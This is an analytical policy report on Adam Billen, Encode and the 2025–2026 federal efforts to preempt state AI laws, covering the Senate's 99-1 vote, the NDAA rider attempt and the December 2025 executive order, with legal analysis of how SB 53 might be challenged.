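# Adam Billen and Encode on federal attempts to override state AI laws after July 2025

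## Who Adam Billen is and what the July 2025 vote settled

Adam Billen is co-executive director of Encode, a youth-led American advocacy group that works on artificial intelligence policy. Since the spring of 2025, he and Encode have opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws. The first was a ten-year ban on such laws in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on July 1, 2025. Supporters tried again through the annual defense bill that autumn, an executive order in December, and a House draft in 2026.

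Sneha Revanur founded Encode in July 2020, while in high school, and it now has policy staff in Washington and Sacramento. Billen was its vice president of public policy during the 2025 fights. Encode credits him with work on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against AI-generated nudes, on two state bills (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act), and on limits to AI in nuclear weapons operations that Congress wrote into the defense act for fiscal 2025. He was not a neutral party, because he was defending state bills he had helped to advance, but he had also lobbied for federal AI law, and Congress had passed some of it.

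### Preemption with and without a replacement

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which is called federal preemption. It can displace a state law that conflicts with it, or all state law in a field that Congress means to occupy alone. Congress can also specify in a statute what states may not do, which lawyers call express preemption. It can set a federal floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a federal ceiling, which forbids stricter rules.

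In this dispute, a moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide written for the R Street Institute from the supporters' side, class it as express preemption. O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, calls it a prohibition rather than preemption, because preemption traditionally replaces state rules with a federal standard.

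Congress has previously blocked state rules without replacing them. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, cites the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while Congress was cutting federal rules on the same matters. But the Act was narrow, and states kept their laws on pilot licensing, airport zoning and airlines' liability for damaged luggage. Where Congress has preempted very broadly, as with medical devices, it has also built a dense federal regime. The 2025 moratorium was broad and provided no federal rules to replace the state laws it covered, and Bullock found no precedent for that combination. His account gives a better test than the dispute over the word, which is to compare how much state law a bill removes with how much federal law it supplies.

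Supporters wanted breadth because they feared a patchwork, their word for many differing state rules that a company must follow at once. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states, and argued that the cost of compliance would fall hardest on startups. O'Donoghue conceded part of this, noting that Colorado and Utah, for example, require different disclosures, so a firm needs a separate process for each. But she knew of no clear case in which a company could not obey both states' AI laws.

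Three state laws come up again and again:

- California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains.
- New York's RAISE Act, in the final version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, places similar duties of disclosure and incident reporting on developers of the most advanced models, according to Davis Polk (2026).
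- Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and RAISE follows on January 1, 2027. Colorado replaced its Act in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law. The new law keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties but drops the duty of care, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, making three states with such laws by the count in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

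None of these laws was in force when the Senate voted in July 2025. The New York legislature had passed RAISE only weeks earlier, and SB 53 was still a bill. Most of the existing laws at risk were narrower. O'Donoghue's examples include Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses from AI imitation, and a Wisconsin rule requiring political advertisements to disclose AI-generated content. Both are easier to explain to voters than a safety framework for frontier models, and Billen's side made its case by pointing to similar everyday harms.

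### The moratorium in the budget bill

The ban cleared the House Energy and Commerce Committee on May 14, 2025, as part of a budget reconciliation bill. Reconciliation bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. However, the Byrd rule excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other purpose. Inside Global Tech (2025) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, gave a budgetary reason for the ban, saying it would "safeguard" $500 million that the bill set aside to modernize federal computer systems with AI. At the same session, Representative Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, read aloud from letters opposing the ban, including Encode's.

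The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. Before the vote, its drafters added an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a funding condition: states that wanted certain funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program would have to refrain from regulating AI. Cruz maintained that only a new $500 million was at stake. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the text could apply to the whole $42.45 billion program. They still disagreed on June 30, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Two days earlier, Encode (2025) had sided with Cantwell, arguing that a state that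 accepted any of the new money would put its existing share at risk. The dispute mattered because a state can give up a slice of $500 million much more easily than broadband money it is already counting on.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the ban because it threatened state laws on child safety and privacy. In a last compromise, she and Cruz agreed to shorten it from ten years to five and exempt more state laws. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*, the deal collapsed during the Senate's overnight session of amendment votes, and Blackburn joined Cantwell, Ed Markey and Susan Collins in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1.

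Encode led a letter to Congress against the moratorium with Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. Seventy-seven groups had signed it by May 21, and more than 140 by late June. Demand Progress (2025) also says that it led a coalition of more than 140 groups, and it ran a campaign with Encode and the Technology Oversight Project to track senators' votes. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected too. Encode's claim that Billen "helped defeat" the moratorium seems about right.

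### What Billen argued, and what each argument needs

Billen's own words from this fight amount to two short statements, which Encode and its allies used more than once. Encode's unsigned text and the coalition's letter are often more sharply worded than his statements.

His most concrete argument was that state laws protect people from harm already under way. In an early June Encode release welcoming a letter against the moratorium from 260 state lawmakers, he warned that Congress would expose millions to "harms that are already happening—from deepfake pornography to AI-driven fraud". He added that victims everywhere would still be vulnerable without state action. Senate Commerce Democrats later circulated the passage as Encode's statement in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

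The argument relies on two questionable assumptions, that the moratorium would have blocked the laws that protect people and that no other laws would have protected them. The House text exempted criminal statutes, which would have preserved at least some deepfake laws. Frazier and Thierer also stress that general laws on fraud, consumer protection and civil rights apply to AI, and that the ban would have left them in place. Congress had also just acted on deepfake pornography through the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Billen had worked on. His case was stronger where a state had written a rule for AI because the general law fitted badly, as Tennessee did with voice cloning. It was stronger still for harms that no legislature had yet encountered, and he ended on those, asking Congress to preserve the states' ability to respond to "rapidly emerging risks".

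The second argument was against repealing state protections without replacing them. Encode, rather than Billen, put this most plainly, saying that Americans would lose protections they rely on, "with no federal safeguards to take their place." The coalition overstated the point in its letter when it wrote that AI companies would get "no rules, no accountability, and total control", since general law would still have applied. Encode's milder version holds up better, and it had support inside the industry. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, objected that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave neither state action nor a national policy.

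Frazier and Thierer, who supported the moratorium, reply by citing the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, in which Congress removed state barriers without creating a new regulatory regime. They credit that restraint for the growth of the internet. O'Donoghue answers that the 1998 law dealt with a narrow question of taxation, whereas the moratorium covered a whole sector. Her answer is stronger, but the case against the moratorium depends on the absence of federal rules. Against a bill that contains real ones, opponents would have to argue that those rules aren't good enough.

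Billen also appealed to the record of the past decade. In a May 21 release from Common Sense Media (2025), he said the public had relied on state governments for "what little protection they have" against fast-moving technologies such as social media, and now AI. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's chief executive, made the better-known remark about repeating "the same mistake we did with social media." Billen's statement only implied that Congress had failed to act, but Encode said so outright in its June release. The argument is that Congress will fail to act because it has failed before. This is reasonable, though not certain, since Steyer himself counted one AI safety law that Congress had passed. The argument also assumes that state social media laws protected people, and neither release offers evidence that they did.

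His last argument was about motive. "Big Tech knows it can stall legislation in Congress," he said in the same statement, and so it wanted to strip states of the power to enforce their laws. If he is right, a promise to write federal rules later means little, because the companies asking for the delay could prolong it. His claim assumes that large companies were behind the moratorium and that they could keep Congress from acting afterwards. There is good evidence for the first assumption. The measure was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). But it also had support from outside the industry. Frazier and Thierer list among its supporters Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, the state with the broadest AI law on the books. O'Donoghue adds that the big technology firms had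 not asked for a moratorium when the White House invited proposals for its AI plan earlier that year, so they seem to have taken an opportunity rather than followed a long-standing plan. Billen gave no argument for the second assumption, that the companies could stall Congress.

Encode also raised practical objections in its June 28 release, arguing that small states would face lawsuits they could not afford and that states would start giving private citizens broad rights to sue in every AI bill. The second point presumably follows from the ban's design, since a state that may not enforce its own law has reason to let residents enforce it instead. Supporters of preemption should have worried about this objection, because businesses tend to dislike private lawsuits even more than they dislike regulators.

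### What the vote left open

The Senate struck one provision from one bill and adopted no principle about state AI laws. The same senators could still pass a similar ban a month later, and the president could still act without them.

The 99-1 margin also overstates the Senate's opposition to preemption. Cruz, who had spent June defending the provision, voted to remove it after his deal with Blackburn failed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Cantwell herself welcoming the result, partly because it let the Senate work on "a new federal framework".

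Opponents could fairly make the narrower claim that preemption was still possible after the July vote, but that its supporters would have to concede more to get it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group in the campaign, concluded that freezing state laws "without a serious replacement" was politically hopeless. Bullock reached much the same view by counting votes. Outside reconciliation, Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, and those senators would want some federal AI policy in return.

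Before the vote, Cruz had already said he would put a ten-year moratorium into another bill, his planned "AI sandbox" bill. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products while the government relaxes some of its rules. He introduced the SANDBOX Act later in 2025. The AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* lists it among bills that "function as a moratorium" by blocking state laws, though this is a critic's reading of the bill.

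A stand-alone bill of that kind would need 60 votes. A few weeks after the Senate's decision, Steyer wrote in The Hill's *The AI law moratorium isn't dead yet* that he expected the ban to return either as a stand-alone bill or inside a larger one, possibly the annual defense bill or year-end spending legislation.

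## The attempt to use the defense bill, November and December 2025

As Steyer had guessed, Republican leaders considered using the defense bill. On November 17, 2025, Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News that they might add a ban on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill. The Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We're still looking at trying to do that." President Trump backed the idea the next evening. StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) quotes the post in which he called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill".

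The attempt lasted fifteen days. On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the NDAA "wasn't the best place for this to fit", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). He added that Republicans were "still looking at other places".

### Why supporters chose the NDAA

Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for more than six decades, and few members want to vote against one. Members who dislike an addition to the bill, known as a rider, will usually accept it to save the rest, so the bill attracts supporters of measures that could not pass alone. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*, leaders could write the ban on state AI laws into the compromise text that the House and Senate were negotiating, or offer it as an amendment on the floor. The first route would probably have spared supporters a separate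 vote on the ban, like the one they had lost 99 to 1 in July.

The NDAA was also exempt from the Byrd rule, so they no longer needed a budgetary reason for the ban, but they now needed 60 votes in the Senate. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the provision "a poison pill" within hours of Scalise's interview and promised to block it. Punchbowl had already noted that congressional leaders don't like riders that reduce support for the defense bill.

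Nobody outside the negotiations saw any preemption text. Neither the House nor the Senate had put preemption in the NDAA it passed, and Scalise published no draft or outline, as MacKenzie pointed out for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*. *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) reported that the wording was still unknown on the day Scalise gave up. Opponents therefore argued against a provision they had not read. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) used the failed summer moratorium as a guide to what the provision might contain. That was sensible, but the drafters may have changed their approach since the summer. A Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2025) reported that some proposals then circulating would have replaced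 state rules with a narrow set of federal standards.

### What Encode signed

Billen appears to have made no public statement of his own about the NDAA attempt, but Encode signed two letters about it.

The first letter went to congressional leaders and the heads of the armed services committees on November 19. More than 250 organizations signed it, and Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) shows that Demand Progress, rather than Encode, convened them. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) lists "Encode AI" among the signatories. The signers argued that people adopt new technology when they trust it, and that holding companies liable for harm builds that trust, as it did with the automobile. They listed harms that states were already addressing, including sexualized chatbot conversations with minors, biased healthcare decisions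 and deepfake pornography.

They also claimed that a company could deliberately design an algorithm that causes foreseeable harm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". That was a strong claim about an unpublished text. In the letter's next sentence they were more careful, conceding that general laws, such as tort and antidiscrimination law, might survive, but arguing that regulators could not enforce them without the disclosures that AI-specific laws require. This is a better argument than anything Encode or Billen had offered on the point in the summer, since it explains why leaving general law in place may not be enough. It works best for hiring or lending software, where a rejected applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved, and less well for deepfakes, where the victim can usually see the harm.

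Encode signed the second letter, to Trump, on December 5, with about twenty child safety and family groups. The signers mainly wanted to prevent an executive order, but they also said they had spent six months organizing against the moratorium and "preemption in the National Defense Authorization Act". They accepted that a patchwork of state laws "could inhibit AI innovation" and asked for a federal child safety standard that would act as a floor, leaving states free to legislate on future threats. The full letter is in the Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025).

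These letters are also the best outside evidence for a claim in Billen's biography. World Without Exploitation's *Adam Billen* credits him with having "twice worked to defeat moratoriums on state AI regulation", while Encode's *Adam Billen*, which is more recent, mentions only one. The letters confirm that his organization opposed the second attempt, though they don't show what he did himself. Encode makes the larger claim on its website that it "built and still run[s]" the coalition against congressional attempts to block state AI laws. That fits the first fight, when Encode headed the main letter, but in November other groups did much of the visible organizing.

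Most of the other letters came from officials:

- On November 20, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked fellow Democrats to commit to opposing the NDAA itself, according to the Office of Senator Markey (2025).
- On November 24, more than 290 state lawmakers from both parties wrote to Congress, according to MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*.
- On November 25, 36 state attorneys general objected through their national association, as Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back Again Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* recounts.
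- On November 26, the association of state technology chiefs, NASCIO (2025), objected to preempting the states "before a federal framework is even in place".
- On December 2, whistleblower groups sent a letter that Encode did not sign, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They noted that California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks even when the company has broken no law, and they refused in advance to trade state laws for a federal whistleblower act.

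### The case for one national rule, and the reply

Supporters of preemption began their argument with the volume of state lawmaking. Every state introduced AI legislation in 2025, and 38 of them adopted or enacted about 100 measures, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures reported by MeriTalk. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) cited the count as evidence of a thicket of state rules, though it mistakenly placed all 100 measures in July. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) cited it to show that states were doing what Congress had not. The totals alone don't establish either reading. No more than about one in ten of the year's more than 1,000 bills became law, and the figures don't show how many of those laws place duties on private companies.

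Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made the economic argument to a House Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025. AI products become more useful as more people use them, so he warned that a "regulatory cacophony" would do particular damage by making it harder to share data, win users and connect systems across state lines. The burden should be worst for small firms, because reading and complying with a law costs about the same regardless of how many customers a company has. The National Small Business Association had joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in supporting the summer moratorium, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

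Kevin Frazier, Thierer's co-author on the moratorium guide, was more concerned with who writes the rules. In *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), he wrote that technology companies tend to follow the strictest state's rules. If a developer builds one national model to California's specifications, Utah and Texas cannot in practice choose lighter rules, even though their residents never voted for California's legislators. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, he acknowledged that courts tolerate some spillover between states. The Supreme Court, for example, let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs raised anywhere. But he argued that some AI bills could deny all Americans access to a product because of one state's preferences.

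The third concern was China. Trump wrote that without a single standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". In Lawfare, Frazier and Thierer quoted Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, warning against regulating "like Europe or California regulates". On this view, delay from state rules is worse than an ordinary business cost because a rival's lead may be hard to reverse.

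The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which signed the December letter with Encode, answered the cost argument by asking why "a multi-trillion-dollar industry" should find it hard to obey state laws when most other industries manage. This applies to Meta and Google but not to a ten-person startup. A better answer is that the best-known AI laws in New York and California, RAISE and SB 53, apply only to the largest developers. Bloomberg reported that the tech industry aimed much of its lobbying at rules in those two states. The small-firm argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's original Act, which covered businesses that merely used AI.

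Frazier's argument is harder to dismiss, because a frontier model is one product sold everywhere. Still, SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and a company can publish a safety plan without withdrawing its model from Texas. His objection would apply fully to a state law that barred a model's release. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* used the democratic point against preemption, arguing that it leaves companies free to lobby Washington while state representatives can do nothing for their constituents.

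The California Attorney General (2025) answered the argument about China by pointing out that California, which has some of the most active technology regulation, is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. This shows that regulation and growth can coexist, though many of those companies settled there long before the state regulated AI. The New Republic accused preemption's backers of inconsistency because some of them also wanted to sell advanced chips to China. But someone could support both if, for instance, they wanted Chinese firms to depend on American hardware. Still, Congress was hardly treating the NDAA as a bill for winning the AI race. MeriTalk reported that negotiators also left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have made American chipmakers offer their products to domestic buyers before selling abroad.

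According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), states tend to regulate better when markets differ from place to place, when consumers gain more from local rules than firms lose from inconsistency, and when local regulators have the expertise. By that test, states have a good claim to regulate election advertising and protect consumers. Their claim to regulate the safety of frontier models is weaker, because few states have technical staff and the risks cross borders. The case for a national rule is therefore strongest for frontier safety laws, the kind Billen had done most to advance. But it is a case for a federal rule on frontier safety, and in November 2025 nobody had shown the public one.

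### The complaint about procedure

The November letter called the rider "yet another egregious attempt at sneakily incorporating AI preemption" into other legislation. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told StateScoop there was "no argument to be made that this has anything to do with defense". Billen was in an awkward position because he had used the previous year's defense bill to limit AI in nuclear weapons operations. Tech Policy Press' *Adam Billen* describes those limits as the first of their kind. Encode says the provision made it US policy that AI must not compromise nuclear safeguards and that a launch must always require positive human action by the president.

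The charge of inconsistency mostly fails because the two measures differ in their relevance to defense. Defense bills ordinarily cover control of nuclear weapons, but not voice cloning, hiring software or companion chatbots, all of which a ban on state AI laws could reach. Supporters of preemption could reply that competition with China is a security matter. They could also cite the November letter against Encode, since its signers warned that unregulated AI might aid cyberattacks and the production of biological weapons. If frontier AI is that dangerous, a rider confined to frontier safety might well have belonged in the NDAA, but a blanket ban would not have.

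Relevance to defense doesn't answer the complaint about secrecy, because a rider can concern defense and still reach members too late for them to read it properly. Neither Billen nor Encode seems to have made the argument from relevance in public; it is an inference from what the two provisions covered. Encode clearly doesn't object to making AI policy through defense legislation, since it also lists among its wins language on AI reliability research in a Senate defense spending bill for fiscal 2026.

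### Why the attempt failed

Neither chamber voted on the rider, so no roll call shows who stopped it. The most direct evidence is the Bloomberg story. It reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led the late push with support from Republican leaders, but that members of the defense committees, who were writing the bill, resisted in both chambers. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said on December 2 that the two sides were "kind of dug in". The committees had a nearly finished bill to protect and little to gain from a fight over AI.

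Democrats made that fight likely. A supermajority of the Progressive Caucus had voted to oppose any preemption language in the NDAA, and Republicans could not reach 60 votes in the Senate without Democratic help. But moderate Democrats had told Punchbowl that they would consider preempting state laws if a federal standard came first. Several conservative Republicans took the same view.

Other Republicans objected on principle. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called the proposal "a subsidy to Big Tech" that would stop states from protecting children and controlling the demands of data centers. Opposition from Republican governors and attorneys general made it safe for Republicans in Congress to oppose the proposal too, because they could side with their own state against the president. However, 36 attorneys general signed their letter in November, down from 40 in May.

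The outside campaign grew from about 140 groups to more than 250. A YouGov survey found that 57% of Americans opposed preemption through the defense bill and 19% favored it, according to the National Law Review's *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025). The Institute for Family Studies, which commissioned the survey, was campaigning against the rider. Letters and polls probably helped keep wavering members from switching sides, but Encode's signature, one of more than 250, doesn't show how much it contributed.

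Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the defeat to the supporters' initial demands. They twice asked for preemption without a meaningful federal standard, and each time they united child safety groups, populist conservatives and the left against them. This explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for opponents in both parties who would have accepted some form of preemption. Transformer reports that by the end, even the head of a group financed by both the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had endorsed a broader federal framework than the industry would have accepted six months earlier.

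Encode and its co-signers told Trump on December 5 that Republican leaders had "agreed with us that it was unwise to include preemption in the NDAA". Scalise had conceded less, since he objected only to the defense bill as the place for preemption. The signers had also learned, within hours of Scalise's announcement, that the White House was considering an executive order, which would not need Congress.

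## The executive order of December 2025 and what followed from it

The White House had been working on that order since at least November 19, 2025, when a six-page draft leaked. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) gives the draft's title as "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the White House then held the order back while members of Congress, including Republicans, objected. Trump signed a revised version on December 11, nine days after Scalise gave up on the defense bill.

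### What changed between the draft and the signed order

Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, compared the two texts for the Institute for Law and AI and found their instructions to agencies virtually identical. The title changed to "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which Bullock considered misleading because the order's main aim was still to get rid of state laws.

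The most telling change from the draft was the removal of a passage about California's SB 53. The draft had described the law as a response to a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might cause a catastrophe, and blamed such laws on people pursuing "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt to bend regulation to their own advantage. Encode had formally sponsored SB 53, so the accusation covered Billen's organization whether or not the drafters had it in mind. The signed order criticized only Colorado's AI Act by name. Bullock thought the change lowered the odds that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

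The White House also added exceptions. The draft had called for a bill preempting state AI laws without exception. Under the signed version, the bill may not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data center matters, or the state's own purchase and use of AI. But these exceptions apply only to the proposed bill. As Bullock pointed out, nothing in the order stops the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one.

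### What the order directs agencies to do

An executive order is a set of instructions from the president to the executive branch. It does not repeal state laws. This one did not claim to, and it gave the Justice Department no new grounds to sue. The Brennan Center explains that the department must rely on a federal statute or the Constitution to challenge a state law. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigns the work as follows.

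| Who | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create the AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Declare states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD money not meant for building networks | March 11, 2026 |
| All agencies | Assess whether they can make other grants depend on a state's AI laws | No date |
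| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs | March 11, 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Begin considering a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list |
| White House advisers on AI and on science | Draft a preemption bill for Congress | No date |

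### Taking SB 53 through each route

Commerce could easily put SB 53 on its list, because it would only have to conclude that the law conflicts with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, without proving anything in court. The order specifically directs Commerce to identify laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 works mainly by compelling disclosure. But listing the law would leave it fully in force.

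The task force would have to win a lawsuit to stop California from enforcing SB 53. The order suggests suing under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted. Andreessen Horowitz had promoted this theory three months earlier in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025). Perault and Ramaswamy accept that few state AI bills openly favor local companies. They rely instead on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. They add that a state may not control business conducted wholly outside its borders, and cite a 2025 appeals court ruling against a Minnesota law that affected insulin prices in out-of-state sales.

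The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the 2023 Supreme Court ruling that upheld California's pork law. Bullock reads it to mean that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately discriminates against outsiders. Perault and Ramaswamy read it more narrowly. They note that six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test, and that the Court stressed that farmers could convert their whole operation, keep a separate herd for California, or stop selling there. An open-source developer has no such choices, because anyone can take its model and use it in any state.

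That is a real difference between pork and software, but it adds little to the case against SB 53. The law covers only the largest developers, and Bullock says every frontier developer already writes and publishes the kind of safety protocol it requires. The government would therefore have to show that a fairly small burden clearly outweighs the law's safety benefits, and Bullock doubts that a federal judge would overrule a legislature on that question. A claim of discrimination would be weaker still, because many of the leading AI companies are based in California.

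The task force could also argue that existing federal regulations already preempt SB 53, but it would need to find one that conflicts with the law, and the federal government had issued few rules for AI. A First Amendment claim might be more promising. Perault and Ramaswamy mention recent decisions in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that comparable disclosure rules for social media burdened free speech. They set the question aside, but a First Amendment claim seems to fit a disclosure law better than an argument based on *Pike*, a case about cantaloupes.

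The funding route would leave SB 53 in force but make it expensive for California to keep. An estimated $21 billion or more in BEAD money is at stake, about half of the program. Commerce would have to list SB 53, declare California ineligible and defend the decision in court. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) identifies a November 2025 ruling on transport grants as the closest precedent. The Department of Transportation had required states that took the grants to help enforce immigration law. A federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its powers under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily, and violated the Spending Clause, from which courts derive limits on the conditions attached to federal money.

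California could make all three arguments about BEAD. Congress created the program to extend broadband, and Bullock found nothing in the statute that appeared to let Commerce withhold the money for unrelated purposes. He declined to predict who would win, because the Rhode Island ruling could be overturned on appeal and the two programs differ. Cruz's summer proposal had a stronger legal basis, because Congress can change the terms of its own program, which an agency generally can't do. For other grants, each agency would have to examine its own programs. If the law behind a grant allowed such a condition, the agency could ask California to sign an agreement not to enforce SB 53 while the grant lasted.

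The remaining agency routes look weaker. The FCC would have to adopt its own disclosure standard and show that Congress had empowered it to preempt state AI laws. Its main statute covers telecommunications and information services, and Bullock says the precedents place AI systems in neither category. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption whom Bullock quotes, called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The FTC would have to argue that SB 53 makes AI models give deceptive answers, but it is hard to see what it could base that argument on, since the law regulates companies' disclosures, not their models' answers. Congress could still preempt SB 53 outright, and the order's named exceptions would not protect a law on frontier safety.

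### How Billen and Encode responded

Billen and Encode appear to have published no response to the November draft. The closest is the letter that Encode and the child safety groups sent Trump on December 5. On the day Trump signed the order, Billen spoke to NPR, in a story that Michigan Public (2025) carried. He said that even if courts overturned everything in the order, "the chilling effect on states' willingness to protect their residents" would be "huge", because states would fear a direct attack from the administration. He said the purpose was "to create massive legal uncertainty and gray areas" and let companies do as they liked.

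Other opponents focused on whether the order was lawful. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology said of the draft that a president "cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop". Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts", according to MacKenzie, in *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*. *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption*, from the Center for Humane Technology, raises a policy objection close to the one Encode had made in the summer. It argues that the order would leave a gap in accountability because it came with no federal framework ready to enact.

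Billen's objection differs from both because it would hold even if the order failed in every court. He argued that state legislators would anticipate a fight with Washington and avoid it. Bullock, writing as a legal analyst, explained that a state might eventually win a case over its broadband money but wait years for the funds, and that this prospect alone could deter legislators. He expected the effect to be strongest in conservative states, which often have small budgets and large rural populations, and whose politicians have reason to avoid a quarrel with a Republican president. California and New York could more easily do without the money.

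The claim about motive is harder to support. Billen offered no evidence that the White House wanted uncertainty for its own sake, but the order's stated purpose is to hold back the most burdensome laws until Congress sets a national standard. Companies' lawyers also did not treat the order as permission to ignore state law. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) advised companies to keep assuming that states would pass and enforce AI laws, and predicted that the order would have limited practical effect in the short and medium term.

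### The reply from the order's defenders

Supporters argued for one national rule, as they had during the NDAA fight. TechNet, an association of technology executives, called the order an important step toward clear and consistent rules. R Street's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* again stresses the burden on startups.

Sacks argued that the federal government could override state AI laws because it has the power to regulate interstate commerce. That was a weak reply, since the Constitution gives that power to Congress. A better reply is that the order directs agencies to act "consistent with applicable law", limits the BEAD penalty to what federal law allows, and leaves preemption by statute to Congress. Hall was right that the president cannot preempt state law by order, but that alone doesn't make this order illegal. A court would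 have to judge each lawsuit, grant condition or agency rule separately.

Sacks also promised that the administration would oppose only the most onerous state rules. "Kid safety, we're going to protect," he said, in remarks quoted in LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*. Center for American Progress' *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* predicted that the administration would break this promise and use the order to intimidate states.

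### Missed deadlines and one lawsuit

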